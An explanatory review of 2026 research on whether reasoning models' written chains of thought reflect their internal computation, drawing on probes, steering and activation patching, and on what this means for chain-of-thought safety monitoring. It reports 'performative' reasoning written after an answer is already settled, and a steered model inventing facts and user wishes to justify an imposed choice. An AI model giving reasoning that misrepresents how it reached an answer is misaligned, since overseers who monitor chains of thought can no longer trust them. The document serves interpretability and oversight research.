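Truncation tests stop a chain of thought early and check whether the model's answer changes. Researchers with access to the network can also look for the answer in its activations while the model is still writing. If a probe can read the answer long before it appears in the text, the later steps may not have influenced it.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used both approaches on two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The models answered four-option questions from MMLU, which mostly require recall, and harder ones from GPQA, which usually take several steps.

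### Three ways to predict the final answer

At successive points in each chain, Boppana and colleagues tried to predict which option the model would eventually choose, right or wrong. They used three methods:

- An attention probe reads the activations at all the tokens so far. It learns which tokens to weight most heavily, then gives each option a probability.
- Forced answering cuts the chain off and makes the model choose a letter immediately.
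- A monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the question and the chain so far. The researchers told it not to solve the question itself, and to make no prediction unless the text showed a preference.

For R1 on MMLU, the best attention probe predicted the final answer with 88% accuracy, averaged over all positions. A probe that used only one token's activations had 32% accuracy, little better than chance.

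On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the chain, while the monitor could not identify the answer until later. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave R1's eventual answer a probability above 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On GPQA, all three methods were much less accurate at the start and improved gradually.

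### How the gap is computed

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still deciding. To measure this, they plotted each method's accuracy against position in the chain and fitted a smooth curve to each plot. They then averaged the difference between the probe's slope and the monitor's, taken at intervals of 5% of the chain.

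Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% over a chain, and the monitor's from 25% to 95%. If position runs from 0 to 1, the average slopes are 0.15 and 0.70, and the difference is 0.55. The text is then revealing an answer that the probe could mostly read at the start. These are the differences the researchers measured:

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
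|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

These figures measure the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement, not the gap in their accuracy. A probe that stayed 40 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score zero. R1's 0.012 on GPQA therefore means only that the probe and the monitor improved at about the same pace. The probe's much lower starting accuracy is better evidence that R1 had not yet settled on an answer.

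The probe's accuracy could also have started low because the researchers trained it on MMLU and applied it to GPQA unchanged. But forced answering, which needs no training, showed the same pattern. On MMLU, the monitor's instructions probably widened the gap, because a reader willing to guess could predict many answers to easy questions without any text.

How early the probe became accurate also depended on the size of the model. Boppana and colleagues ran the MMLU test on four smaller models trained to imitate R1. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the chain, whereas in R1 itself it was accurate almost immediately. The questions were the same, so the difference depends on how hard they are for each model.

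The rest of a chain can still be useful after the probe is confident of the answer, just as someone who is fairly sure of an answer may go through the alternatives to check it. On MMLU, stopping R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original performance. The remaining text rarely improved the answer, but it could still have been a check, since most checking rarely improves the answer either.

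### Backtracking and confidence

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "actually" and change course. If they did this just as often when they were already certain, the words would be a poor guide to what was happening inside the model. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. They then separated the chains in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more from start to finish.

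For R1 on MMLU, these turning points made up 2.0% of steps in the confident chains and 4.5% in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%. According to the study's summary, turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in confidence, but a twofold difference is much weaker than that. Hard questions may cause both the lower confidence and the extra backtracking, without either causing the other.

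Within a chain, the timing of reconsiderations was less consistently linked to shifts in the probe's confidence. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a large shift as at other times. GPQA did not show this pattern, and the results changed with the length of the window and the size of shift that counted as large.

In single cases, the probe's predictions can closely match the written reasoning. Asked what a line of code would print in Python 3, R1 first favoured the answer that was right for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 wrote about the difference between the versions, and both the answer in the text and the probe's prediction changed.

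### Changing the choice by steering

A successful probe doesn't show that the signal it reads affects the answer, because a network may hold information it never uses. One can test this by changing the signal. If the network doesn't use the signal, pushing the activations along the probe's direction should flip no more answers than an equally large push in another direction.

Two teams made this test with yes-or-no choices. They recorded the activations just before the reasoning began and calculated

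v = average activation before "yes" − average activation before "no"

They then steered the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations while it wrote, or subtracting it to push towards "no".

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports experiments on five small Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models, none of them reasoning models, with tasks such as judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible. On most tasks, using activations from before the model had written a word, the probe scored a randomly chosen "yes" case higher than a randomly chosen "no" case more than 90% of the time. For every model and task, steering along the probe's direction, v, flipped more answers than steering in random directions. Strong steering in random directions also flipped up to about half the answers, as expected if it reduced the model to guessing.

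Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied two reasoning models deciding whether to use a software tool. A probe could read the decision before the first reasoning token about as well as in the other study. The researchers report that steering flipped 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. With the strongest push, the rates were:

| Model and benchmark | Flipped to not using a tool | Flipped to using a tool |
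|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none, so the effect was specific to v.

Qwen often defended the imposed choice in its written reasoning. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Qwen normally explained that it could not play music, but under steering it argued that it should set the volume to 100. Two language models classified the steered chains, and they agreed on 58 cases in which Qwen had switched to using a tool on When2Call. In 53 of these, the chain relied on facts or user wishes that Qwen had invented.

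### What steering leaves open

Both teams kept steering the model while it wrote its reasoning and its answer. The steering could have changed the reasoning, which then led to a different answer, or it could have changed the answer directly. Cox and colleagues found examples consistent with each possibility. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and its answer followed from that. Another wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were.

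Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered Qwen with its reasoning switched off. On When2Call, the strongest steering towards using a tool then flipped 29% of decisions, compared with 62% with reasoning on. Part of the effect may depend on the written steps, but steering also acts on more tokens when the output is longer. Steering only once, before the first written token, would help separate these explanations.

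A model can also change an answer that a probe could read before the model wrote anything. Cox and colleagues asked their models whether sentences contained anachronisms, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima. The probes were almost perfect on this task, and replacing the chain with an ellipsis changed at most 14% of answers. But replacing the chain with one that argued for the wrong answer changed 52% to 78%.

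Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. Their probe still worked well on anachronisms, but steering flipped barely more answers than random pushes did. They suspect that reasoning models' answers depend more on the written tokens. The tool-use results show that steering can work on such models, so the outcome may depend on the model, the task or the method.

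### Reading the next word instead of the decision

Another, simpler reason a probe for the final answer can succeed is that a model's activations have to contain information about a word just before the model writes it. If that word is the final answer, the probe may be detecting what the model is about to write rather than a decision it has already made.

Han, Kim and Jeon separated the two in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (November 2026) by looking at moments when a model was about to name a wrong candidate. They used artificial puzzles with several named candidates and kept only the chains that ended in the right answer. They trained two probes of the same design at the token just before the first wrong name, before the model had mentioned the right one. One probe predicted the next candidate the model would name, and the other its final answer.

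| Model | Next candidate (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

Accuracy in reading Qwen's next candidate from its activations was 73 points above chance, compared with less than four points above chance for its final answer. Chance is higher for the next candidate because that candidate is always wrong, so there is one fewer option.

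The probe could read the final answer from Qwen's activations only just before Qwen wrote it in its conclusion. It was right 18% of the time at 16 tokens before the answer, 39% at four tokens and 86% at one token. To check that the probe could have found an earlier signal, the researchers added an artificial one to the activations. With that signal at a tenth of its full strength, the probe's accuracy on the final answer rose to 32%. The probe could still have missed a weaker signal or one in a different form.

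Qwen may not have worked out the answer before it began reasoning. The researchers found no sign of it in the activations at that point, although 98.7% of Qwen's chains ended correctly. Llama scored at chance when it answered immediately and 51% when it wrote out steps. On puzzles like these, a probe should find little until late in the chain, so the results don't contradict the early readings on MMLU. But they show that a high score from an answer probe alone doesn't establish that the model has decided.

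### The counterexample and the failed controls

Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, on 467 MMLU questions. This time they used an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*, at every position where the next option the model would mention differed from its final answer. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 points, and the probe for the next option beat its baseline by 23. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the next option keeps changing during a chain while the final answer stays the same.

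The probe predicted the model's final answer at 40 points above the baseline even before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe picked the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it was not just working out the correct answer from the question. This supports the main finding of Boppana and colleagues on easy questions, but it doesn't show when the model settled on its answer.

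The two experiments differed in task, model, probe and choice of positions, so any of these could have reversed the result. Han and colleagues tried to find out which by testing two models on both tasks with the same kind of probe. On the puzzles, some of the probes for the next candidate failed to learn. Such a failure doesn't show whether the activations contain the information, so there was no valid comparison between the tasks.

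An earlier test on a small version of R1 also failed a check. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored 43% where chance was 33%, probably because models tend to discuss the options in order, so the researchers did not count the test as evidence. They also tried steering at the point where the model gives its answer, but this changed none of 400 answers. Because the method did not work, they drew no conclusion about causes.

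They then tried a cruder test, replacing all the activations in one layer just before a candidate's name with those from just before another candidate's name. The model wrote the other name 70% of the time, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. Its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any replacement. This exploratory test suggests that which candidate the model names next can change without affecting its conclusion.

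### The case for reasoning in the activations

In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that researchers should study reasoning mainly as a series of internal states, which the written steps only partly reflect. Wang compares this view with two other explanations of why written steps help. The model might rely on the meaning of the text, or it might benefit from the extra computation regardless of what is written.

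Wang's evidence is that chains of thought often leave out what influenced an answer, that probes can detect whether an answer is correct before the model has finished writing it, and that steering a few internal features can improve reasoning without written steps. Extra computation alone would not explain why particular internal features matter. Wang concedes that many of these experiments did not hold computation constant, and proposes the latent view as a default that may fail on some tasks. It would count against the latent view if repeated experiments that held computation constant found that changing the text had more effect than changing the activations.

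That test favours the latent view from the start. A written step can affect the answer only by changing later activations, so editing activations could, in principle, reproduce any effect of editing the text. Many activation changes, however, correspond to no possible text. Editing activations should therefore give more control over the answer even if the model relied on every sentence it wrote.

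Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens*, make a different claim, about what readers can learn from the text. They accept that intermediate tokens improve answers but object to treating them as thoughts, because training doesn't guarantee that the steps are correct. Their example is the "aha" that DeepSeek's researchers admired in R1's chains. A person's "aha" marks a sudden change of mind, but the model's next forward pass differs from the last only in having one more token of input.

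This shows that writing "aha" does little to the model. It doesn't rule out that the earlier text had already shifted the activations in a way that made "aha" more likely. The higher rate of turning points in R1's less confident chains is modest evidence that this sometimes happens.

*Beyond Semantics* (2025) argues that intermediate tokens can help a model without having a meaning that people can interpret, though it doesn't claim that they never have one. It concludes that relying on these tokens for safety monitoring in critical settings is unwise until there is better evidence that they correspond to the model's internal computation.

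### Evidence that models compute through their steps

Some of that evidence comes from multi-step arithmetic. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) found that models computed the intermediate and final results as they wrote the chain, and had not worked out the answer by the time they finished reading the problem. The researchers concluded that these chains faithfully reflect the internal computation.

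In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) tested whether activations from the written steps affect the answer. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, 32 word problems, once with written steps and once without. They then copied the outputs of selected attention heads at the written tokens into the run without steps, just before the model gave its answer.

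Copying activations from one head at a time had no meaningful effect, but copying them from many heads together moved the model's output towards what it produced with written steps. Activations from a different problem's chain had a weaker effect, and random activations did not reproduce the effect. The chain activations therefore carried some information about the particular problem and some that was useful more generally.

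The researchers also disabled the identified heads. The number of problems solved with written steps fell from 21 to 0, whereas disabling randomly chosen heads reduced it to 12. But disabling the identified heads also reduced correct answers on plain sums without written reasoning, from 11 to 3. It disrupted the format of the answers as well. The experiment shows that activations from the written steps can influence the answer, but not that the model used the steps as a reader would understand them.

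### How far difficulty explains the difference

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. R1's answers to recall questions were readable from its activations at the start of the chain, while its answers to harder science questions became readable as the chain was written. Cox and colleagues saw the same difference in their models. Their probes were weakest on logical deduction, where written steps helped most. The steps may do little more than check or present an answer that the model can find in one pass, but when it can't, it has to do some of the reasoning through the text.

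Difficulty may not be the only cause of the contrast, because the two benchmarks also differ in subject and in the kind of thinking they require. The contrast is also only partial, since GPT-OSS 120B still scored 0.227 on GPQA, more than half its figure for MMLU. Steps can differ even within a single chain. Zhao, Sun and colleagues measured how much each step affected the prediction, and found that some had a strong effect but most had very little.

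The objection from Kambhampati and colleagues would also hold on the hardest problems. A model may need to write something without that text having to make sense to a person, as the gains from filler tokens show. The arithmetic study by Kudo and colleagues is more directly relevant here than the study by Dura and colleagues, because it compares the model's computation with the results the model wrote down.

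A stronger test would keep the form of the problem fixed and vary only the number of dependent steps. At each length, researchers could look for the final answer in the activations before the model writes an intermediate result, then change that result in the text. If the model relies on its written steps to compute the answer, then in longer problems the answer should become readable later and should more often change to match the altered result.
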